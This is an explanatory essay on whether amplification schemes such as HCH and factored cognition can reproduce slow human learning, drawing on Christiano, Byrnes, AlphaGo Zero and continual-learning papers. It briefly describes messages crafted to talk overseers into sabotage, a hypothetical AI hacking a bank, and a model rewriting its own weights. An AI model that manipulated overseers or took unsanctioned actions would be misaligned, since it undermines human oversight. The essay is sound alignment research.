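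### A function longer than the episode

Christiano also described a case in which he could prove that amplification fails. Suppose a person's brain holds a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to learn a string's value is to give the person the string, at one bit per second, and wait for their answer. The values are random, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Let N be the length of the amplification procedure in seconds.

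1. Call a policy "short" if a machine could carry it out using a table of f for all strings of up to N bits and no other information about f. The policy that never answers is short, because it doesn't use f at all.
2. Suppose that policy A is short. In its amplification, A⁺, the person works with A for N seconds. The table is enough to reproduce whatever A does. It is also enough to reproduce whatever the person does, because nobody can hear more than N bits in N seconds. So A⁺ is short too.
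3. The same reasoning applies to the next amplification and to every one after it. However many rounds there are, the result is short.
4. The table contains no information about f on strings of N + 1 bits. On those strings, a short policy can only guess.

With N = 3, for example, there are 15 strings of three bits or fewer, counting the empty string, and 16 strings of four bits. A group that has collected the values for all 15 still knows nothing about the values for the other 16. Copying a person partway through an episode doesn't help, because no copy can continue past the third second. If the procedure lasts a day, N is 86,400, and the group still can't find the person's answer to a string of 86,401 bits.

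This applies to slow change if we read the string as a person's experience and f as what the person would think after it. We can then learn from one-day episodes anything the person would think after a day or less with a subject. If f really is random, those episodes give us no information about what the same person would think after a year.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is just arbitrary bits, Christiano wouldn't mind losing it, because any other bits would do as well. If f holds details of someone's values, he would fall back on the rough safe policy he recommends wherever a system knows too little about what people want. The loss is a problem if f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it might lose out to a competitor that has it.

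The proof also depends heavily on f being random. Suppose f is 1 when a string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. One person can listen to the first N bits and write down whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The next person reads the note, hears the last bit and works out the answer. Together they have evaluated f on a string that neither had time to hear in full, and a long enough line of people could do the same for a string of any length.

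This relay works when the first part of the string has a summary s(x) that, together with the rest of the string, determines the final answer. The summary must be short enough to read within an episode, and people must be able to produce and use it. For the odd-or-even question, one bit is enough. For a random f, the only adequate summary is the string itself, which the next person doesn't have time to read.

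The obstruction arises whenever nobody can work out the later answers from the earlier ones plus a readable summary, so f need not be truly random. If the brain computed f with a secret key, as in a cipher, f would follow an exact rule and still look random to everyone else. Human experience surely lies somewhere between the cipher and the count of ones. People forget nearly everything they see, and much of what they remember follows regular patterns, so a short summary may keep most of what matters, though they also learn things they can't report. The proof shows that an obstruction is possible, but whether one exists for physicists or translators depends on facts about people.

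### Knowledge that needs the whole sentence

Wei Dai, who has examined Christiano's proposals at length, gave translation as a realistic example. A translator has learned to turn English into French from a huge number of paired sentences, but can't list the rules. The only way to get at this knowledge is to give the translator a sentence to translate, so a system that splits the sentence among several people loses the knowledge.

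If several helpers each translate part of "The old man the boats," the one who receives only the first three words will translate a phrase about an elderly man and have no reason to report a problem. Someone who reads all five words may stumble, go back, and realise that "man" is a verb and that old people are crewing the boats. The mistake is also hard to correct, because the other helpers' pieces look fine too.

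Christiano would divide even a sentence that anyone can read in two seconds, because he wants to restrict what each person sees. A message could be an attack, meaning that it makes its reader stop cooperating, as a clever argument for sabotage might. A majority vote among ten copies of the person would not protect against this, because all ten would fall for the same argument. The set of permitted messages therefore has to be small enough to test.

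One tester who writes a message every thirty seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, and ten testers produce two million. Christiano guessed that testers who look for attacks deliberately will find them ten to a thousand times as often as they would by chance, which would make it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million random messages. He felt fairly safe with a set of that size and fairly unsafe with a set of 10³⁰.

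William Saunders, who wrote an explanation of the scheme for other researchers, calculated how little this allows. A set of 10⁸ possible messages is enough to cover every two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and 10³⁰ is enough for every phrase of about seven words. For images in sixteen shades of grey, the same two sets are enough for six pixels and 24 pixels.

Saunders distinguished two versions of the proposal that readers had conflated. In high-bandwidth oversight, each person has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as time permits. In low-bandwidth oversight, each person sees only messages from a small fixed set and passes on longer material without looking at it. Because the set is finite, a developer could record the person's response to every message and then replace the person with that list. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts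 that a huge arrangement of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

Bandwidth makes a large difference to slow change. A high-bandwidth system keeps what a translator has learned from twenty years of French, at least for texts that fit within an episode, while a low-bandwidth system loses most of it. Saunders thought the low-bandwidth version no longer fitted the description of an AI that learns to reason from humans, because people would first have to make their reasoning explicit and the AI would learn from that. He also warned people who found the high-bandwidth version intuitively plausible not to count Christiano's confidence in the whole approach as further support, since Christiano mainly had the low-bandwidth version in mind.

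Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway, even though translations would get worse and the system might eventually contain no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. Each task would go to an "impoverished overseer", a person who can respond only to about the billion most common queries. He thought this might be acceptable as long as many such overseers together could still learn from the world by consulting dictionaries, collections of translated text and human translators. The trained model could store what they found. He would therefore give up the translator's existing skill and try to build an equivalent from scratch.

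Christiano had some evidence that a group can replace a skill that people exercise at a glance. He had played three rounds of a game where two debaters tell a judge what is in a picture the judge can't see. One debater says the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. If the other objects, the first supports the claim with a simpler one, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. But three rounds are very few, and the debaters could see the whole picture and already knew what a cat looks like.

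Dai replied that splitting tasks would damage more than translation. A person must understand what the user meant to divide up a request sensibly, and people can't fully explain how they do that either. Speakers with a shallow knowledge of a language often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so an impoverished overseer would take requests too literally without realising it. The overseers could try to learn understanding from other people, but they would face the original problem again, because long exchanges expose those people to attacks and short ones don't draw out what they know. Dai also wondered what such overseers could do that ordinary machine learning couldn't.

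Christiano didn't regard every misunderstanding as a failure of alignment. If an AI told to make money undetectably hacked a bank because it didn't know that its user would object, he would call that incompetence, and he expected a capable system to avoid such an obvious mistake. This helps with safety, but it doesn't show how short episodes could reproduce the translator's sense of how a sentence should sound.

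### Ramanujan's notebooks

Alex Zhu, who wrote a guide to Christiano's research, illustrated the same difficulty with an example from mathematics. Other mathematicians have confirmed most of Ramanujan's claims, so explicit, step-by-step reasoning can evidently be used to check them. But as far as Zhu knew, nobody since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. Zhu therefore doubted that anyone could have come up with the claims through any amount of explicit reasoning.

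The doubt matters because Christiano wanted HCH to meet a standard he calls ascription universality, set out in *Towards formalizing universality*. This requires HCH to be better informed than any slightly less powerful computation, under every reasonable interpretation of what that computation believes. For example, an observer might infer from a chess program's moves that it "believes" a pawn is worth three extra turns. To meet the standard, HCH would have to match an AI that proved theorems by hunches like Ramanujan's.

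Defenders of HCH can reply that people in the tree may use an intuition simply because it works, without reproducing it. If the AI's conjectures have proved true a thousand times, they can reasonably trust the next one, as they would trust a thermometer with a good record. They need to understand more only if the AI has information that its record doesn't reveal, for example if it has been telling the truth in order to mislead people later. To find that out, they might have to analyze the AI's reasoning. One participant in the discussion pointed out that this could take far more computation than running the AI, perhaps because it would require a new theory of how good mathematical guesses work. But Christiano's definition allows only a small increase in computation.

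Another reply is that Ramanujan's flashes of insight were less mysterious than legend has it. In one story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house m have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave every solution.

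Setting the two totals equal gives m² = n(n + 1)/2. If x = 2n + 1 and y = 2m, this becomes

x² − 2y² = 1,

which is a Pell equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve those. House 6 on a street of eight is one solution, since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 7 + 8 = 15. A commenter on Zhu's question judged that an experienced mathematician could see the way to Pell's equation within a minute, and would think of continued fractions a fraction of a second later.

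The taxi story is similar. When G. H. Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and remarked that his cab had the dull number 1729, Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, says that Ramanujan had already recorded this fact in one of them. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him.

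This makes Ramanujan seem much more like other mathematicians, and the commenter concluded that a system able to imitate a modern Fields medallist could imitate him too. But on this account his speed came from thousands of hours spent with such equations, which is what critics mean by slow change. A model that imitates the medallist would start with some of the benefit of that kind of experience. A tree of newcomers would have to find another way to recognise Pell's equation in a puzzle about houses, and the notebooks would help them only if somebody thought to look there.

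### Watchers in a meeting

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for its bearing on AI safety, describes the mind in a way that would explain why looking in the right place is so hard. He thinks a person's understanding consists of many small routines running in parallel. Most are inactive most of the time, but each can interrupt when it detects a situation it applies to. When a chess player looks at a position, one routine triggers the thought of protecting the queen. Another triggers the thought of moving a pawn, the player imagines the new position, and this activates further routines.

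Byrnes gives the example of the rule that Python programs run the same on Windows and Mac. The rule has exceptions, but a programmer can rely on it because other mental routines activate when an exception might apply. File paths trigger one, code that draws windows and buttons triggers another, and calls to the operating system trigger a third. The programmer doesn't have to go through a list of exceptions before writing each line, and probably couldn't produce a complete list.

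Byrnes compares this to sitting through a team meeting, where you may say nothing for half an hour, then speak up when somebody proposes an idea that you tried last week without success. In factored cognition, he says, you present your report and leave, and if something you know becomes relevant later, "too bad, you've already left the room". He was "cautiously pessimistic" that people could figure much out under that constraint, though he allowed that it might work.

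Harth had reached a similar view by watching himself think about hard problems. He felt as if he were waiting for the right explanation to appear, and he seemed to consciously control only which question to consider next. But he told Byrnes not to dismiss factored cognition too quickly, since a problem may have a solution that nobody has found yet.

Everyone in a tree could, for instance, return after each remark and check whether it reminds them of anything. If a mind had 100,000 watchers and a line of thought took 1,000 steps, that would be 100 million checks, about as many episodes as a tree with four levels of delegation contains. So the number of checks isn't prohibitive. But the person who tried the idea last week no longer exists, and a new helper has only that person's note. The note may record that a method failed on a certain kind of data. If someone then proposed the method under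 another name and for a different purpose, a colleague who had spent the week on it would recognise it, but the helper would have to recognise it from the note.

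## The case that training can supply the slow change

Training might give a model an understanding closer to that of a colleague who spent a week on a problem than that of a helper who read a note about it. Proponents agree with the critics that hard intellectual work needs slow change, but they think this change can build up between the episodes a model imitates rather than within them, either in the model's weights or in a written record that grows for years. Iterated amplification leaves room for this, because each distillation changes the weights and the next round of episodes starts from the changed model.

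### Go in half-second episodes

Christiano has offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, shows the idea most clearly. Its single neural network provides a snap judgement of a board position, consisting of a probability p for each legal move, based on how promising the move looks, and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, the program also searches through 1,600 simulated continuations in about 0.4 seconds. The network's probabilities direct the search to promising moves, and its estimates evaluate the positions reached. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked without searching.

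Training then teaches the network to anticipate the search. Let π be the share of simulations that the search spent on each move, and let z be the result of the finished game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to make

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

as small as possible, where the sum runs over the legal moves. (A further term keeps the weights from growing too large.) The squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the sum pulls the snap judgement towards the search's conclusion. If the network gives a move 10 per cent and the search spends 960 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the new target is 60 per cent. In similar positions later, the network will suggest the move at once, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

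AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, that version reached 5,185 with search. Without search, it reached 3,055, nearly matching the 3,144 of the program that had used search to beat the European champion two years earlier.

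Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber developed much the same scheme for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. The search is the expert, the network is an apprentice that learns to imitate it, and improving the network in turn improves the search.

AlphaGo Zero spent less than a second on each move in training, and after each game it kept only the moves, the search results and the score. Over millions of these episodes, its weights came to hold something like an expert's ability to judge a position at a glance. Harth doubted that a tree of people could add to its members' primitives, the steps a mind takes immediately, but training does add to a network's primitives. The program didn't follow the human route, though. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, while human beginners learn about them early.

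### How a learner can tell that it has improved

Yudkowsky objects that Go supplies an external measure of winning. The rules determine who won, however badly the network judges a position, and z brings that result into the training. The Go network he imagined, which improves only up to a point, has no such check. Successors trained to go straight to its later states would only reach the same limit sooner.

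Open-ended thought looks more like this than like Go. When someone spends ten years forming a new concept, no rule determines at the end of each day whether she has succeeded. Christiano's scheme can only use people's judgement in place of z.

Mathematics lies in between, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A reader of Steven Byrnes's work pointed to a new system that used this check, and thought it worked in a way that resembled how human mathematics makes progress. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before proof assistants existed. The check also can't show whether a definition is worth having, which mathematicians often learn only from what others later do with it.

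### Imitating a learner

Byrnes argued in 2026 that only a real learning algorithm, not imitation, can supply slow change. One of his examples is the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. It chooses actions and has a rule for permanently changing its weights so that later actions will be better. It keeps improving as it runs, even with no expert to copy. He counts AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, and the human brain as learners of the same broad kind.

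He says these learners acquire new ways of thinking about the world as well as new information, and that each thing they learn can support the next. No set of notes could replace the twenty years it takes a 15-year-old to become a 35-year-old expert, and no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

Suppose that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, is trained to predict each move a deep Q network makes while learning the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of learning. If someone then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play, it may play about as well as the Q network did by the end. But Byrnes says it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves until it plays far better than the Q network ever did in training.

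His reason is that this story contains two learning algorithms. One trained the transformer to predict moves and has stopped. The other trains the Q network by changing its weights. To imitate the second, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

An ideal imitator using Solomonoff induction, which compares every possible program with the evidence, would eventually find the Q network's learning algorithm and run it, but it would need infinite computing power. Ordinary training finds only the transformer that comes closest. Byrnes thinks a search for whole learning algorithms takes far too much computation to happen by accident, since even ambitious searches cover about 100 bits' worth of options, a tiny fraction of the information needed to specify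 a learning algorithm. In practice, the only way to know what a large learner will be like after millions of steps is to run those steps and change real weights, which is no longer imitation learning.

Byrnes makes the same argument about a person he calls Joe. A language model can imitate Joe today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. It can't imitate the month of learning itself, or at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a field that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. If the geniuses were human and were sealed in for the equivalent of 100 years, they would come out with new sciences. He allows that future language models might reproduce one minute of their work.

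This is a serious problem for a model that has only copied short episodes, because the recordings show minds at various stages but not how they got from one stage to the next. But it doesn't rule out iterated amplification. AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by imitating its own search, and its weights keep changing as long as the search finds better moves. An amplified group of people or models could take the place of that search if it produced anything worth learning. Byrnes doubts that language models could, and believes no closed system of them can form useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. He does expect someone to invent real continual learning eventually, as an explicit algorithm that updates weights.

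### Linear algebra from the textbook alone

Byrnes's best-known test case is a language model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, or on modern text from which someone has removed every trace of it. The model then gets a set of linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it can't answer tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, or take the subject further.

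The concepts of linear algebra, such as matrices, rank, determinants and eigenvectors, are explained in terms of one another. "A square matrix is invertible exactly when its determinant is not zero" means nothing to a reader who lacks all three ideas. After weeks of study, the sentence starts to make sense to a student because her brain has changed, and she can then use it to understand the next one. Her notes help very little by themselves. If she could send them back to herself before she began, her earlier self would still need the weeks of study. Byrnes thinks that the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped to create the subject, wouldn't solve the model's problem either.

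One reader of the post disagreed, first pointing out that a language model can leave notes for itself, for instance about where to look the next time a certain bug appears. Byrnes used the linear algebra case to answer that the model reads its notes with the same weights as before, so if it can't understand the textbook, it won't understand notes about the textbook either.

The reader then argued that stored activations can substitute for changed weights. As a model reads, it keeps some of the activations from every earlier word and uses them to process each new one. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a good explanation, the activations from that explanation can help it process later passages much as a weight change would. The reader granted that current models are bad at this.

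Byrnes's reply concerned serial depth, the number of steps a network can take one after another. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and produces one token, a word or part of a word, per pass. A layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed there. For example, layer 4 at the 72nd token can't use what layer 7 computed at the 12th. If eigenvectors make sense only after matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication only after matrices, the network has to work through all three in one pass, then start again from the bottom layer at the next token.

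The reader agreed about a single pass but said that writing removes the limit. The top layer's output determines the next token, which the bottom layer reads on the next pass. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore take up to 60,000 steps in a row. But another participant noted that only a single token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom each time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries less than 17 bits, while one layer's activations may consist of thousands of numbers.

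Byrnes wasn't persuaded, because the model's own writing only adds more text to its context window. Textbooks already explain that a matrix can represent a linear transformation, and he claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model with no training in linear algebra. The reader accepted that this would settle the question if true, but thought such a text might exist for a model of the near future. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to try another when one fails. The result might be messy and wasteful, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

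This is the same dispute as the one about people who hand on notes, on a much smaller scale. Here the forward pass is the episode and the text is the external record. The answer again depends on whether there is a good enough summary that a newcomer can absorb in the time available. Serial depth strictly limits what one pass can do. Byrnes predicts that no text can overcome this limit, but nobody has proved it.

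Some learning can also happen within a single pass. MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* describes a proof by Akyürek and colleagues that a transformer can hold a small linear model in its activations and train it on the examples in its prompt. Another reader of Byrnes's post estimated that a network can carry out at most about one such training step per layer in each pass. Dozens of steps are enough to fit a line to some points, but training AlphaGo Zero took vastly more.

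### Vintage models and invented laws

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it, but Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford came fairly close in April 2026. They released a language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (Willison, 2026). *Introducing talkie* describes testing a series of such models on Python, a programming language from 1991. Each model was given a few Python functions as examples and had 100 tries at every problem. In one success, the model had to decode a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. It was given the encoding program, and its answer was the same line with a plus changed to a minus.

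The model must have learned something about what the line does, even if it had 100 chances. But reversing one operation is much simpler than building on a field. This kind of test could count against Byrnes's argument only if it included problems whose solutions look nothing like the examples.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from text on a larger scale. Experts wrote 500 contexts full of knowledge that models were very unlikely to have seen in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Ten models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. The average was 11.8 per cent on tasks where the models had to find laws in experimental data or work inside a simulated environment. One model tried the tasks without the contexts and solved less than 1 per cent, so the models were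 learning something from what they read.

Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. They may not measure conceptual understanding either, because many of the failures came from ignoring information in the context, which is different from failing to understand it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the tasks' requirements to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements. Twelve methods for helping models learn from a context did little better than giving them the full text.

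Byrnes also thought ordinary experience supported him. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, models do worse on unusual private code than on familiar kinds of work, and mathematicians reported that AI had not come up with useful new concepts. He wrote this before AI-written proofs of famous conjectures appeared in the autumn of 2026, though a proof can settle a conjecture without introducing a concept that changes how people think.

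### Can a frozen network learn to learn?

In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues reported results that seem to contradict Byrnes directly. They recorded the complete learning histories of many reinforcement learners and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history up to that point. The transformer then improved at new tasks by trial and error while its weights stayed frozen. They called the method algorithm distillation, and the ability to learn this way is known as in-context reinforcement learning.

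Byrnes is skeptical of the result because the new tasks were simple and much like the old ones. A network trained on many agents' searches of rooms for a hidden goal can learn what a successful search looks like. It can then try likely places and remember which one held the goal, without having learned how to learn anything else.

A reader answered with later work by Louis Kirsch and colleagues, who scrambled the inputs and actions of their training task so heavily that an imitator couldn't rely on its details. The reader thought one of their graphs showed the imitator outperforming its teacher. Byrnes suggested that the imitator had probably also trained on later parts of the teacher's history, which the graph left out, and the reader conceded that he had misread the graph. Byrnes compared the imitator's performance to beating a video game boss on your second try after watching a friend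 spend an hour working out how. That would show you had learned about the boss, but not that you had learned how to learn.

He proposed an easy test, which is to train the imitator on recordings that stop well before the teacher reaches its best play, then see whether it keeps improving past the point where they end. The same reader also cited OmniRL, a system that learned to do new kinds of task after training on many randomly generated decision problems. It still did no better than good agents trained specifically for each kind of task.

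Another reader built a network that imitates a simple rule for choosing among slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. The rule needs only two numbers for each machine, how often the player has tried it and what it has paid on average, so for ten machines the network has to track 20 numbers, which its activations can easily hold. A deep Q network's state includes all its weights, so success with slot machines is weak evidence about Atari.

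The distinction becomes less sharp if the network can change some of its own weights while it runs. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, trained networks of this kind. At each step, such a network chooses an address in its weight matrix, new content to store there, and how much of the old content to replace. During training it had to classify images from one task, then a second, then the first again, so that it would find a way of learning that didn't wipe out what it already knew. The rule it found beat human-designed rules on a standard test with handwritten digits, but on harder images it fell short of methods that start from large pretrained models. So a network can learn how to learn, at least on small problems, when it can store what it learns in its weights.

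### Writing a document into the weights

If understanding has to be stored in a model's weights, a fast way to write to them would help. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) does this with an adapter, a small addition to the weights. The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + αBA, where B and A are thin matrices and α is a scaling factor. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, changing a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads a document once and produces the adapter in under a second.

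On reading comprehension questions, the adapted model without the document achieved 82.5 per cent of the original model's score with the document. Ordinary training on the same document took at least 40 seconds and usually much longer. In another test, the hypernetwork, which had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, almost perfectly stored a number hidden in texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the base model could read only 8,000 tokens.

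One of Byrnes's readers offered this as evidence that language models were catching up with human learning. Byrnes thought the ideas were cool but didn't count them as real continual learning, and the way Charakorn and colleagues train the hypernetwork supports him. If c is the document, x a question, y an answer and H(c) the adapter, training reduces the difference between

p(y | x, c) under weights θ and p(y | x) under weights θ + H(c).

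The adapter is trained to match the answers the unchanged model gives with the document in its context. If that model can't understand a linear algebra textbook, a perfect adapter will reproduce its confused answers without the book. The method removes the need to reread the document. For slow change, a second reading would have to go better than the first because of what the first had left in the weights. Charakorn and colleagues found that the adapted model gave slightly better answers on two sets of long documents when it saw the text again, but they suspect the adapter was making up for passages that the model had lost track of or that the researchers had cut.

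Later versions are larger or more flexible. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) used an adapter to write documents of up to 4,096 tokens into a model with 284 billion weights, about twenty times the size of earlier models. On a test of how well it can recite, the model correctly predicted the next token of an unseen document 84.9 per cent of the time with the adapter, against 63.4 per cent without it. *vSFT* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly changes its weights during use by turning a supervisor's verbal feedback into adapters. This is closer to apprenticeship, because the supervisor can respond to the agent's latest mistakes.

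In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the means to run itself. Without any training, the model found the cause of its errors and changed the weights responsible, which raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it hadn't seen. Over its first eight sessions, its accuracy only went up. A two-billion-weight model from the same family made no edits.

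Byrnes said that a closed system of language models couldn't put useful new concepts into its own weights. This model did add something useful to its weights, though it may have corrected a bad habit rather than formed a concept. The system also wasn't entirely closed, because the graded answers served the same purpose as the score in Go. Each edit replaced the previous one, so the rising accuracy doesn't show that one lesson built on another, as a student's lessons do.

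### One lesson after another

Neural networks have long tended to lose what they knew when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and broad early training have greatly reduced the problem, since developers routinely train language models in several very different stages without ruining them. But *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow.

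*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the main weakness of language models is cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the old ones. Language models have learned from an enormous number of tasks, but they learn an entirely new field less efficiently than one might expect from that experience.

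*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods for teaching one small model to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. A method that improved the written prompt raised the finance score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology. The most stable method changed the weights while pulling the model back towards its own earlier answers, and was the only one to finish at or above the starting level in all three subjects. Methods that compress the context hardly helped with new tasks.

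The comparison favours weights over prompts, but it mostly tests whether a model can avoid forgetting. The study also defines forward transfer, which is how much learning some subjects improves a model's score on one it hasn't yet studied. If a model scores 40 per cent in biology at the start and 46 per cent after learning finance, the forward transfer is six points. This would be a good measure of intellectual growth, but the researchers deliberately chose three subjects with little in common, so there was not much to transfer.

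Written records did better in a setting where a model's own earlier actions shaped its later tasks. The model succeeded more often with either a growing playbook of advice or changes to its weights than it did unaided, however long the chain of tasks, although success still fell as the chain grew. Byrnes objects to relying on records alone, using the example of Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who must invent a cheaper laser scanner with a database of 1,000 textbooks. Grog looks up a safety rule for pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser is, and he would need years of study before he could use the database.

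Language models already know about lasers, so they are in Grog's position only where a field doesn't exist yet. The reader who argued with Byrnes about linear algebra thought much of AI research could proceed with concepts people already have. Another reader suggested combining records with training. A context of ten million tokens holds roughly what a teacher says in a year. A model could work with a context that size for a few months before developers trained its successor on whatever had succeeded. Each generation would begin with some of the last one's experience in its weights. What the developers count as success would determine whether ten such generations would know how to form a good concept or only have longer experience with the old ones.

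### Where the three positions part

- **Time.** Critics suspect that days away from a problem do work that extra copies can't do, while defenders of short episodes count only the hours of thought, and those who rely on training count the rounds of learning.
- **Concepts.** Critics think a person has to rebuild a new concept inside one mind before using it well, whereas defenders would divide it among many people and supporters of training would form it in weights that every copy shares.
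- **Practice.** The more that years of practice store as instant recognition, the more explicit steps a tree needs to replace it, and the more a training process has to find for itself.
- **Writing.** Defenders need most of what an expert knows to fit into notes that a newcomer can use, while supporters of training can let some of it stay unwritten if the weights pick it up from examples and results.
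- **Tests.** Success by people working in short shifts would support the defenders most directly, while the case for training needs models that learn each new subject faster because of the last one.

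## Whether time away from a problem does work of its own

Stuhlmüller wanted to test factored cognition on puzzles that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning. A tree of short episodes doesn't include that overnight break. If the break itself helps people find the solution, extra copies may not make up for its absence. Psychologists use the term "incubation" for the gain, if any, from setting an unsolved problem aside and returning to it later.

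### Poincaré on the omnibus

The classic report comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In 1908 he recalled his work, nearly thirty years earlier, on functions he called Fuchsian. After weeks of work he left home for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation and checked the idea when he got home. Poincaré credited the insight to unconscious work, but he thought such work achieved nothing unless conscious work came first. He also said that unconscious work never produced the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for one.

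Graham Wallas, an English social psychologist, turned reports like this into a theory in 1926. He wrote that creative work goes through preparation, incubation, illumination (when the idea arrives) and verification.

Such reports are weak evidence that the rest did anything. Poincaré was describing events from decades before, and he picked the excursions that ended in a discovery. Nobody counted the ones that produced nothing, and nobody knows what he would have found if he had kept working instead. He may also have thought about the problem occasionally without remembering it. Stories of discoveries in dreams have the same weakness. August Kekulé traced the ring structure of benzene to a vision of whirling snakes, but *Dreaming and insight* points out that such claims are difficult to validate.

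### What a break is worth

To test whether a break helps, psychologists interrupt some people while they work on a problem in the laboratory and let others carry on. One of the best-known experiments used four chains of three links each. Opening a link costs two cents, closing one costs three, and the task is to join all twelve links into a closed necklace for at most 15 cents. The obvious plan, opening one link on each chain, costs 20 cents. The solution is to take one chain apart completely and use its three links to connect the other three.

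*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Silveira let people work for thirteen minutes after they had got stuck, then gave some of them a four-hour break. By the figures textbooks usually quote, 55 per cent of those who worked straight through solved the problem, against 85 per cent of those who had the four-hour break. People came back to the sheet of paper they had been writing on, so they had what they had written as well as what they remembered.

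Most effects are much smaller. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of 117 studies. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, gives their average effect as 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a random person who took a break would do better than a random person who didn't about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if breaks had no effect.

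The benefit of a break was larger for divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, than for puzzles with a single answer. It was also larger when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand. An easy task during the break helped more than a demanding task or no task.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a somewhat larger average effect, 0.39, across 195 results from 52 studies. They agreed that misleading or helpful cues change the effect, but found that it hardly depends on how demanding the break is. This matters for theories of incubation because the advantage of doing an easy task during a break has been one of the main clues to what happens in that time.

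A popular explanation was that easy tasks let the mind wander. In 2012, Benjamin Baird and colleagues reported that people who did an undemanding task between two attempts at the brick exercise thought of more new uses than people who rested, did a harder task or had no break. In *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, Murray, Liang and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with 443 people across two studies. They interrupted participants to ask what they were thinking about, instead of relying on their memory afterwards, and found no sign that mind wandering helped.

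*The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (Du, Gordon and Tolmie, 2025) also found that mind wandering had no benefit for divergent thinking. Its 85 participants listed more uses for objects after a fifteen-minute break, but everyone took the break, so the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. Participants who noticed their minds wandering did improve on easy word puzzles they had already tried. *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025), a preregistered study (its plan was fixed in advance), found a link between mind wandering and progress on a writing task. The evidence that breaks help on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that mind wandering is the reason.

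### Sleep and the hidden rule

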